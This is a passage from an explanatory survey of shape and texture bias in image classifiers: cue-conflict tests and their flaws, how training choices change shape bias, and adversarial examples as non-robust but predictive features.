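Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%, so the last three models were within the human range. They are generative models, which draw pictures from written descriptions, and nobody had trained them to classify. To get a class out of Imagen or Stable Diffusion, Jaini and colleagues added random noise to a picture and had the model reconstruct it once for each class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer was the class k whose reconstructions were closest to the original:

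answer = the k that minimises E[w(t)·‖x − x̂(xₜ, k, t)‖²].

Here x is the picture, xₜ is the picture with an amount t of noise added, x̂ is the reconstruction, and w(t) is the weight for that amount of noise. E is the average over random noise of different amounts. Parti instead directly gives the probability of the picture under each prompt.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise made the diffusion models attend to coarse structure. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. Imagen had received the pictures at 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine texture. When they shrank the pictures given to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, to the same resolution and enlarged them again, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring the pictures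 instead raised it to 96%, the human average, without any retraining.

This shows that a classifier does not need to be generative to score like a person. But the loss of resolution doesn't fully explain the generative models' scores. It cannot account for those of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received pictures at 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels respectively, and OpenCLIP with reduced pictures still scored eight points below Imagen.

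Wolff and colleagues calculate that the most effective blur removes roughly the same fine detail that human vision loses when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. People might therefore follow texture somewhat more often if they could look longer. They would probably still prefer shape, since children chose by shape with real toys in front of them for much longer than 200 milliseconds.

For vision-language models such as CLIP, the score depends heavily on the prompts. CLIP scored 80% when Jaini and colleagues described each class with one prompt and 57% when they averaged over 80 prompts. Using 80 prompts also raised its accuracy on 17 difficult tests from 55% to 71%. The 60% for unaltered OpenCLIP in 2026 also came from the 80-prompt method, so the 57% is the better comparison.

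### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cue-conflict images. It follows shape on 45 of them, follows texture on 5 and gives some other answer for the remaining 950. Its shape bias is 45 / (45 + 5) = 90%, although it recognised the shape in only 4.5% of the images. A classifier with 900 shape answers and 100 texture answers gets the same score.

Shape bias can rise while a classifier gets worse at recognising shape. If shape answers fall from 300 to 240 and texture answers fall from 600 to 80, the shape bias rises from 33% to 75%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed a rise of this kind in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. As they stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks became less accurate on ImageNet but their shape bias increased.

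Measured shape bias also depends on which answers a network may give. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test counts only those that belong to its 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image, its answer counts as "cat", because rabbits are not in any of the 16 categories. Kim and colleagues tested a group of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet both ways. With all classes allowed, the networks matched the shape on an average of 4% of images and the texture on 21%, which would give a shape bias of about 16%. With restricted choices, they matched the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%, which would give about 40%.

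The restriction is reasonable for comparing networks with people, who also had only 16 icons to choose from, but it gives a misleading picture of how a network will behave in use, where three-quarters of its answers to such images would match neither the shape nor the texture. Reporting the shares of shape, texture and other answers separately would avoid most of these problems, and would need only the counts already collected to calculate the ratio.

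Some of the images are themselves hard to recognise, which better reporting would not fix. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that a substantial fraction seemed difficult for both people and networks. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of the images, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so people may sometimes have followed the shape because they could not identify the texture.

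### A test of whole shapes

A network could score well on cue-conflict images by recognising small pieces of an object's outline, such as an ear, without using the overall shape. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and Lee (2023) designed a test in which these small pieces do not help. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs, using the texture sums G without the original positions. These versions keep the fur and many of the smaller forms but lose the overall shape.

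Thirty-two people saw the original and its two scrambled versions side by side for 800 milliseconds and picked the most different one. For a network, the researchers compared its final layer's outputs for the three images and took the image whose output differed most from the other two as its choice. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Observer | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Accuracy at picking the unscrambled image |
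|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| Small vision transformer | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| Medium vision transformer | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| Large vision transformer | 53.8% | 68.5% |

The large transformer had more than twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 but was no better at detecting a scrambled shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, which scores far higher on cue-conflict images, was also no better at this than the ordinary version. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the shape of the whole object.

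The comparison with people is less certain. People could pick the original without recognising the object, because the other two looked like nonsense. They also chose how to compare the three, while each network had to use a fixed measure of difference that it was not trained to use. That measure may account for some of the gap between 69.4% and 85.5%.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the design of the original experiment. The transferred textures include colours and bits of outline, so an answer counted as "texture" may depend on those instead. The texture also covers the background, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

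The objection about the icons applies only to people and is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 96% and 22%, since children prefer shape even when there are no icons. The first two objections are more serious because they affect what the networks' answers mean.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt smaller parts as well. They smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 classes. People again had 200 milliseconds, but they chose from written names and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy as a share of the same observer's accuracy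 on the original pictures.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed the texture and nearly three-quarters when they shuffled the small pieces. They conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Each shuffled piece keeps its texture, so a network that relied on texture alone, such as a cat's fur, should have lost less accuracy.

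But the two treatments were not equally strong. In the researchers' checks, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about 52% of the texture by a combined measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Comparing 80% with 28% therefore doesn't show that the network needs shape more than texture. The network might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape.

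It is safer to compare people and networks on images altered in the same way. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so by this test the network depended more on texture than people did. Some of the loss may still come from the filter making pictures unfamiliar. Familiarity could also help some of the other networks, since Burgert and colleagues note that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble shuffling.

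Removing a cue and putting two cues in conflict also measure different things. A classifier that recognises a cat equally well from its outline or its fur would lose no accuracy if either one were removed. But if an image combined a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, the classifier would have to follow one of them, and it could follow the skin every time. Burgert and colleagues' results therefore do not contradict the score of 22%, but they show that the score cannot measure how much a network needs texture on ordinary photographs.

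Their method has the advantage of working on pictures for which nobody could make sensible cue-conflict images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and aerial pictures and found that the medical networks depended more on colour, and the aerial networks more on texture, than networks for everyday photographs did. The same network design can therefore rely on different cues depending on what it has to classify.

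### Showing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement for the cue-conflict test. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They then used 6,000 source pictures to make images that show one cue as cleanly as possible. People agreed almost perfectly on the shape images (a kappa of 0.98) and well on the texture images (0.80).

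The new score uses a network's full ranking of classes instead of only its first choice. If rᵢ is the position of the correct class for image i, then over N images

sensitivity = (1/N)·Σ 1/rᵢ.

A correct first choice contributes 1, a correct second choice 1/2 and a correct hundredth choice 1/100. The researchers score shape and texture separately, so a network can do well or badly on both. Dividing the shape score by the sum of the two scores gives the network's preference for shape.

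By this measure, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues also found that every version they tested of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 (which learns from images without text) had a statistically significant preference for shape. On the cue-conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP versions showed no significant preference either way.

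The separate sensitivities are a clear improvement, but the new preference score is harder to interpret. It compares shapes such as hourglasses with textures such as brain coral, so it depends on which classes the researchers chose. If they had chosen textures that were harder to recognise, the same networks would have appeared to favour shape more. The images also no longer force a choice between shape and texture, so the test cannot predict how a network will label a cat with elephant skin.

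Part of the evidence for the new test is also somewhat circular. Kim and colleagues expected certain training methods to increase the preference for shape and training against adversarial changes to have no effect. They treat the match between the test's results and these expectations as evidence for the test. But training against adversarial changes might really alter how networks use shape, and a test of shape preference is supposed to determine whether it does.

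### What survives of the original finding

The basic measurement is repeatable. Jaini et al., Wen et al. and Kim et al. all report that, on the cue-conflict images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 follows texture in 77% to 79% of its shape-or-texture decisions, close to the original 78%. But they all used the same images, so their agreement doesn't resolve the objections to those images.

"Texture" is probably too narrow a term for what ResNet-50 relies on. The pictures that supplied the textures also contained pieces of shape, and the network did badly when Burgert and colleagues shuffled pictures in a way that kept texture intact. It is safer to say that ResNet-50 depends more than people do on small patterns, including both surfaces and pieces of outline. The results with 9 by 9 patches show that such patterns contain much of the information needed to classify ImageNet pictures, and people's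 better results with scrambled and shuffled pictures also fit this description.

The evidence no longer supports a general contrast between people and convolutional networks. The same ResNet-50 design kept 28% of its accuracy on finely shuffled images after basic training and 62% after modern training. Wolff and colleagues raised the shape bias of a standard ResNet-101 to 80% just by blurring the test images. Shape bias therefore depends on the particular trained network and on how its images are prepared, and for models like CLIP it also depends on the prompts. A requirement that a classifier have a certain shape bias would have to specify all of these, and should also set a minimum share of images on which the classifier recognises the shape at all.

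## Whether shape preference should set the target

A team could set a testable minimum for shape bias, but it would still need a reason to require one. It might want the classifier to answer "cat" when a picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, though whether that answer is correct depends on what the classifier is for. Or it might have no interest in such pictures and hope that a preference for shape will help the classifier cope with other shifts, such as frost, sketches and new cameras. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

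### The cat with elephant skin

A rule based on shape and a rule based on texture can fit clear training photographs equally well, and more photographs of the same kind would not show which rule to apply to this picture.

Real photographs are less tidy, which suggests an objection. Shadows can make fur look like hide, and a bad angle can make an elephant's outline look like something else, so perhaps the more reliable cue should decide. Suppose cats and elephants are equally common, shape suggests the right animal 95% of the time and texture does so 99% of the time. If the two cues err independently, the odds that a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture shows an elephant are

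(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 5.2 to 1,

or about 84%. But this calculation answers a different question. When the cues conflict in a photograph of a real animal, one of them is misleading, and the calculation estimates which. In the cue-conflict image neither is misleading, because the picture really does have a cat's shape and an elephant's skin.

Biology doesn't determine the right label either. The stable-cause standard supports "cat" for a photograph of a cat with a skin disease, because the animal is still a cat. But a program made the test image from a picture of a cat and a picture of elephant skin, so it isn't a photograph of any animal.

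Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Someone who later scores "cat" as correct is assuming that the classifier should choose the shape because people nearly always do. This is reasonable if the classifier sorts pictures for people, since someone who searches for cats probably wants knitted and painted ones as well. It is a bad idea if the user needs to know what something is made of. A customs officer looking for products from protected animals would want the classifier to report that a handbag is crocodile skin, which the bag's shape doesn't show. People make the same distinction, as when the three-year-olds applied a new noun by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture.

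### What a shape target includes and leaves out

If shape determines the label, then sketches, silhouettes and objects with swapped textures all belong in the target distribution with their labels unchanged. Pictures with scrambled shapes and intact textures do not belong, and neither do camera-trap close-ups that show only a patch of fur.

Shape is only one of the things people use to recognise pictures, so a target based on shape preference alone would leave out many pictures they can recognise. For example, people recognised Burgert and colleagues' finely shuffled photographs. A team that has chosen human recognition as its standard should therefore not substitute shape preference for it.

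For some tasks texture is the better cue. Wood, leather and marble have no characteristic outline, and a pathologist identifies many kinds of tissue by the pattern of their cells. Texture matters for everyday objects too. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, chose 64 classes of animals and 64 classes of man-made objects from ImageNet. They trained some ResNet-50 networks on shape alone, using edge drawings and similar images, and others on texture, using pictures cut into pieces and shuffled.

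| Test pictures | Trained on shape | Trained on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 69% | 74% |
| Man-made objects | 71% | 62% |
| Animals, corrupted | 25% | 28% |
| Man-made objects, corrupted | 34% | 19% |

Shape worked better for man-made objects and texture for animals, whether or not the images were corrupted. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an object's function determines both its class and its shape, whereas an animal's class depends on its biology. They note that zebras and horses have nearly the same outline. The animal result is less certain, because a shuffled piece of an image can still contain an eye or an ear. Even so, a team classifying wildlife has less reason to favour shape than one classifying furniture.

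### Training on repainted pictures

The practical case for shape preference is that noise, rain and snow easily disturb surface detail but leave an object's shape fairly stable. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. Repainting keeps most of the object's shape but replaces its surface with brushwork unrelated to its class. Small patterns are therefore of little use for classifying these pictures. Even after training on repainted pictures, the networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among their top five answers for only 10% of the repainted pictures, far fewer than for ordinary ones.

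A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. It also did better on almost every distortion the researchers tried, including noise and low contrast, though its training had included none of them. Blur was the exception, possibly because paintings contain many sharp edges. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%.

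Training on a mixture of repainted and ordinary pictures avoided most of this loss, giving an accuracy of 74.6%. It also lowered a combined error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. After further training on ordinary pictures, accuracy reached 76.7%, slightly above the ordinary network's.

This is good evidence that adding repainted pictures helps, but weaker evidence that shape preference is the reason. The network with the 81% shape bias was trained only on repainted pictures, while the one that improved on ImageNet-C was trained on the mixture. Repainting also changes colour, contrast and fine detail, and learning to ignore any of these could help a network handle frost or noise.

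Later work by Mummadi and colleagues supports this second explanation. Qiu and colleagues report that Mummadi's group attributed the robustness to the repainting itself, not to shape bias. According to Gavrikov and Keuper, the group also found a way to alter training pictures that increased shape bias without making networks more robust to common corruptions. So more shape bias doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions, though it might still contribute in other cases.

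### Adding one change at a time

Image classifiers are usually trained on randomly altered pictures, a practice called augmentation. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that augmentation affects shape bias more than either the network's design or the training objective does.

They first tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape, using large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design doesn't force them to rely on small patterns.

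Engineers usually train classifiers on random crops of pictures, enlarged to full size, which pushes the classifiers toward relying on texture. A crop can be as small as 8% of the picture, so it may show an animal's fur but not its outline. A ResNet-50 trained on random crops had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 28.4% for one trained on central crops. Engineers use random crops because they improve accuracy, which rose from 70.7% to 76.6% on ImageNet in this comparison.

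The researchers then added changes that work in the other direction. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Change to training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
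| Larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Overall, shape bias tripled and accuracy on sketches rose by about eight points, but the individual steps suggest that shape preference did not cause most of the gain in accuracy. Distorting the colours added 5.7 points of accuracy on sketches but only 6 points of shape bias. The last three changes together added 26 points of shape bias but only 0.7 points of accuracy on sketches, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by nearly five points. Sketches mostly lack natural colours, so learning not to depend on colour may explain most of the gain.

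Accuracy on sketches held steady while accuracy on photographs fell, so the extra shape bias may have offset a general decline. Even so, a team that wanted a classifier for both photographs and sketches would do better to stop after the blur or noise step than to keep raising shape bias.

Augmentation can also make a training objective seem more important than it is. A network trained on unlabelled images with SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary network trained on labelled images. When Hermann and colleagues used SimCLR's augmentations to train the network on labelled images, that network's shape bias rose to 40.4%.

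### Learning from edges

A more direct way to encourage the use of shape is to teach a network with pictures that consist mostly of edges. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, did this with an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so picks up the edges of a moving object but not its uniform surfaces. They started with a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. They then trained a ResNet-34 on the ordinary colour pictures, using both the correct labels and the first network's class probabilities.

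The new network's shape bias was 37.5%, compared with 21.2% after ordinary training. The researchers compared this method with several others on the same ResNet-34 design. In the table, "Edge drawings" means the same procedure with a teacher trained on computer-drawn edges instead of event recordings. Except for ImageNet accuracy, the figures are percentage-point changes from ordinary training, and positive numbers are improvements.

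| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Shifted colours | Sketches | Fine-grained noise | 19 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | – | – | – | – |
| Event camera | 69.7% | +3.6 | +4.4 | +17.4 | +1.6 |
| Edge drawings | 71.1% | +4.3 | +4.2 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| Repainted and ordinary pictures | 72.2% | +0.5 | +7.1 | +19.3 | −0.9 |
| Added noise | 74.4% | +0.8 | +1.7 | +13.4 | −0.8 |
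| Adversarial changes | 66.0% | −11.2 | −2.4 | +28.1 | −1.8 |

The network trained on edge drawings had a shape bias of only 27.0%, but it gained almost as much on sketches as the one trained on event recordings. Shape bias therefore predicted gains poorly even on sketches, where it should matter most. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on both sketches and pictures with shifted colours, even though Gavrikov and Keuper cite earlier studies that link it with higher shape bias.

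The event-camera network was the only one to improve on all four kinds of test, but it lost 4.2 points on ordinary photographs. It held up better than the ordinary network under JPEG compression but worse under heavy pixelation, which breaks up edges. With a stronger training recipe for both networks, its advantage on sketches shrank from 4.4 points to 2.0, so better ordinary training may provide some of the same benefit.

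### Comparing many trained networks

The experiments described so far changed how a network was trained and measured the effect. Researchers also look for a correlation between shape bias and robustness across many already trained networks. This covers more training methods, but it cannot separate the effect of shape bias from the effects of other differences between the networks.

Gavrikov and Keuper measured the accuracy of 48 ResNet-50 networks on four groups of tests: ordinary ImageNet pictures, corrupted or unusually difficult pictures, renditions such as cartoons and sketches, and adversarial changes. They ranked the networks by shape bias and by accuracy, then checked how closely the rankings agreed.

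Most clearly, networks with more shape bias did worse on ordinary pictures. Among networks trained without adversarial changes, shape bias was significantly linked to accuracy on only one of the other three groups, renditions, and that link was moderate. This is unsurprising, because sketches and repainted pictures lack the usual textures. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose with shape bias up to a point and then fell. The most accurate of these networks on renditions and adversarial changes had a shape bias of about 50%.

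A researcher who looked only at part of the adversarially trained group could thus find a strong relationship that does not hold for the others. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that this group was very uniform, since its members differed only in the kind and size of the changes used in training. Their results cannot rule out a causal effect of shape bias, but they do show that it is a bad predictor. One network trained on an extra 100 million pictures was generally better than the basic ResNet-50 but had the same shape bias, 21%.

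Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets*, found a similar mismatch with artificial training images. They trained networks on six collections of computer-generated patterns, each with 95,000 images, then retrained only the final layers on small photographs. The collection that produced the highest shape bias was statistically the least like real photographs, and it did not produce the best accuracy, which came from what was probably the most varied collection. Benarous and colleagues suspect that the highest shape bias came from training on smooth images with hardly any texture to learn. It is no advantage for a network to prefer shape because it has never had a chance to learn about texture, as can happen.

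### Changes that damage shape

The argument for shape assumes that shape survives the shift, but some shifts distort it. Qiu and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to use shape, by replacing half its pictures with edge-based versions, and another to use texture, by replacing half with shuffled pieces. They tested both on 15 corruptions. The shape network had the higher average accuracy, 45.6% against 41.3%, and on frost it scored 46.4% against 33.9%. The texture network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which stretches a picture unevenly. Its lead was 6.6 points on zoom blur but only 0.3 on defocus blur.

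Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with milder alterations. They trained one network on pictures with changed colours and tones, which should encourage the use of shape, and another on shifted, slanted and rotated pictures, which should encourage the use of texture. The texture version again did better on blur, scoring 66.9% on motion blur against 50.9% for the shape version. On fog, the shape version had led by 11 points in the original comparison but trailed by about two in this one. The results evidently depended on the particular alterations used in training as well as on whether they favoured shape or texture. A third network, trained with all the alterations, averaged 61.5%, compared with 58.1% for the shape version and 55.4% for the texture version.

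These results favour training that emphasises shape for a team that expects mostly snow and frost, and the opposite for a team whose cameras shake. A team that expects both should probably train its classifier to use both cues.

### Blurring the test pictures

Wolff and colleagues raised OpenCLIP's shape bias to the human average by blurring the test images. They did not change the network, so differences in training cannot complicate the result as they do in the other studies. But with the blur, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 78% to 72% across 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and distorted images.

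The blur also made OpenCLIP's mistakes more like people's. Error consistency measures how often two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A score of 0 means no agreement beyond that level, and 1 means complete agreement. OpenCLIP's score with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, while the average between two people was 0.43. When the researchers optimised a filter to maximise this score, the result was again mainly a blur.

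So the classifier became more human-like on two measures while becoming less accurate. This was partly unavoidable, because people averaged 72% on these tests, and a classifier that correctly labels the images they get wrong cannot share their mistakes. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible error consistency with people on these tests is 0.674, reached at an accuracy of 67%, and that the maximum approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The lower accuracy is acceptable in a scientific model of human vision, but not in a classifier meant to read signs in fog.

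Blurring shows that a large rise in shape bias can come with a fall in accuracy. It is not a fair test of a network that has learned to use shape better, though, because it removes information and teaches the network nothing.

Wolff and colleagues say that blur removes texture and leaves shape, while Qiu and colleagues say that it damages shape more than texture. They seem to mean different things by "shape" and "texture". Qiu and colleagues represented shape by sharp edges, which blur destroys, and texture by shuffled pieces, which include coarse patterns that survive it. The shape that remains in a blurred picture is the object's rough layout. A requirement for "shape-based" recognition would have to specify whether it means sharp edges or rough layout.

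### Generative training

Imagen's errors also resembled people's, with an error consistency of 0.31. When Wolff and colleagues reduced OpenCLIP's pictures to Imagen's low resolution, OpenCLIP scored 0.35. Low resolution can therefore account for this resemblance, but it explains only part of the generative models' high shape bias.

To find out whether generative training has an effect of its own, researchers need networks that differ only in that respect. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, built such a set from a type of network that can both classify images and estimate how probable they are. For an image x and a label y,

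log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The term log p(y|x) measures how well the network predicts the class, and log p(x) reflects the probability it assigns to the image. The researchers rescaled the two terms so that neither would dominate, then gave the image term a weight of α and the class term a weight of 1 − α. An α of 0 produces an ordinary classifier, and an α of 1 produces a purely generative model. The researchers trained 11 versions with the same design and data.

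Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached about 70% in the best mixed networks. This is better evidence that generative training affects shape bias than the comparison between Imagen and CLIP, which differ in many other ways. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that local texture is often enough to identify a class, but that judging whether an image is plausible requires considering the whole arrangement.

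They also compared the networks with people on six kinds of task, including judging how glossy a surface looks and which parts of a picture matter for recognising it. The closest match always came from a mixture, with α between about 0.3 and 0.8 depending on the task, so the "sweet spot" in their title is a fairly wide range. The purely generative model did not come out best on shape bias because it had never learned to classify, which made its score unreliable.

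The study examines how closely networks resemble people. On distorted pictures, the mixed networks' errors were more like people's than those of the networks at either extreme, but less so than Imagen's. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like network can reproduce human errors and may not be robust.

### Training in the order of infant vision

Newborns see blurrily, with weak contrast and little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Perhaps this helps people learn to rely on shape, since they can't see fine texture at first. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to design a training schedule in which the network's training images gradually become sharper and gain contrast and colour.

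*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks trained on such a diet were more resistant to corruptions and adversarial changes, and better at finding abstract shapes in cluttered backgrounds. It also claims the strongest reliance on shape reported so far. This claim is hard to reconcile with Imagen's shape bias of 99% unless it concerns a narrower group of models or a different measure.

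If these gains hold up, the schedule would be more useful to most teams than blurring the test pictures, which made OpenCLIP less accurate. But the gains would not show that shape preference caused the robustness. The schedule exposes a network to blurred, faded and colourless pictures, and Hermann and colleagues increased shape bias and improved results on sketches by adding blur and colour distortion in no particular order. To show that the order matters, researchers would have to compare the schedule with training on the same altered pictures in random order.

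*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) separates some features of infant vision in networks trained on unlabelled videos of objects. One version's training went from grey to colour, another's went from blurred to sharp, and a third's kept the smooth succession of views that a baby would see. According to the paper, every version recognised objects more robustly in tests covering ten datasets, including cue-conflict images and silhouettes. The third version is the most interesting here because keeping frames in order does not remove texture or colour. If this helps by itself, networks can become more robust without training that suppresses texture.

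### Putting shape into a requirement

A team that cares about repainted or faded road signs can photograph some and require a minimum accuracy on them. This is more direct than requiring a shape bias of, say, 80%, which a classifier could meet while failing on the signs. It also lets the engineers use repainted pictures, colour distortion, edges or any other method that works.

Shape bias can still help the teams find out why a classifier fails. If it recognises clean signs but not rusty ones, and often follows texture when shape and texture conflict, it is sensible to try adding signs with varied surfaces to the training pictures. The melanoma team should be more careful. A mole's colour and surface pattern may be evidence of cancer, so training a classifier to ignore them could remove information it needs. The team should check any such change against biopsy results before adopting it,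 even if it makes the classifier more robust to blur or a new camera.

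## Inputs on which people and classifiers disagree

Under the human-judgement standard, a classifier is wrong whenever people would clearly give a different answer. It can fail by putting two pictures in different classes when people see no difference between them, by giving the same answer for two pictures when people see different objects, or by confidently labelling a picture "dog" when people see only noise. In the last case, it should give no answer.

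### Changes that people cannot see

Let x be a picture that a classifier f labels correctly, and let x* be an altered version of it. By the usual definition, x* is an adversarial example if

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change as a single number, and ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number in the picture. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ₀ counts the pixels that changed. A standard test on CIFAR-10 uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so no number in the picture may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

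Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that this definition assumes people would give x and x* the same label. It uses the limit ε instead of asking them.

Such small changes can matter because they add up. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier relies on a total that adds some of these numbers and subtracts the rest. Moving every number one step in the direction that raises the total raises it by 3,072 steps, while moving each one step in a random direction typically changes the total by only about 55, the square root of 3,072. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail on a carefully chosen change of the same size.

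Researchers had mostly treated these failures as flaws in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the labels, although people cannot see them. They define a feature as any function g that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

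E[y·g(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the training distribution. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y·g(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose cats are +1 and dogs are −1. A feature that measures ear shape might average 0.8, and an allowed change might lower that by only 0.1. A feature that measures a faint pattern in the fur might average 0.3, but an allowed change could lower that by 1, to −0.7. The fur pattern therefore helps distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs but is misleading after the attack. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss.

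Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn anything from invisible patterns alone. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, so slightly that it still looked like the same dog, but an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and they stored it with that label. After they had done this to the whole training set, almost every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

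| New labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures and labels) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The same new label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, even though its figures are the lowest. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns from what people can see will call the dogs in the test set cats, and score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from something other than what people can see.

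In ordinary photographs of dogs, the shape that people can see occurs together with patterns that they can't. The altered photograph separates the two, much as the cat with elephant skin separates shape from texture, and the training labels do not determine which one the classifier should use. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon". Calling the answer "cat" an error assumes that the label depends on what people can see.

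That assumption is sufficient, but the stable-cause standard gives the same verdict, because altering the file did not change the dog that was photographed. The choice of standard matters more when a team decides how to fix the problem. A road-sign team can train its classifier to ignore patterns that drivers cannot see and lose only some accuracy. If the melanoma team trained its classifier to ignore patterns that people cannot see, it would risk discarding evidence of cancer, as it would by training the classifier to ignore colour.

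### How much the relabelling experiment proves

The altered dog might contain faint but visible traces of a cat. Goh (2019) calculates in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy when the new labels are random. This is a substantial share, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained. Such traces are also a less likely explanation for the last row of the table, where they would have to outweigh a plainly visible dog.

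Other adversarial examples do not involve predictive features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that depend on quirks of one classifier rather than on any property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and note that a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures from these examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" to separate them from examples that use predictive features. The classifier's answer to such an example is an error by any standard, since even the training distribution does not support it.

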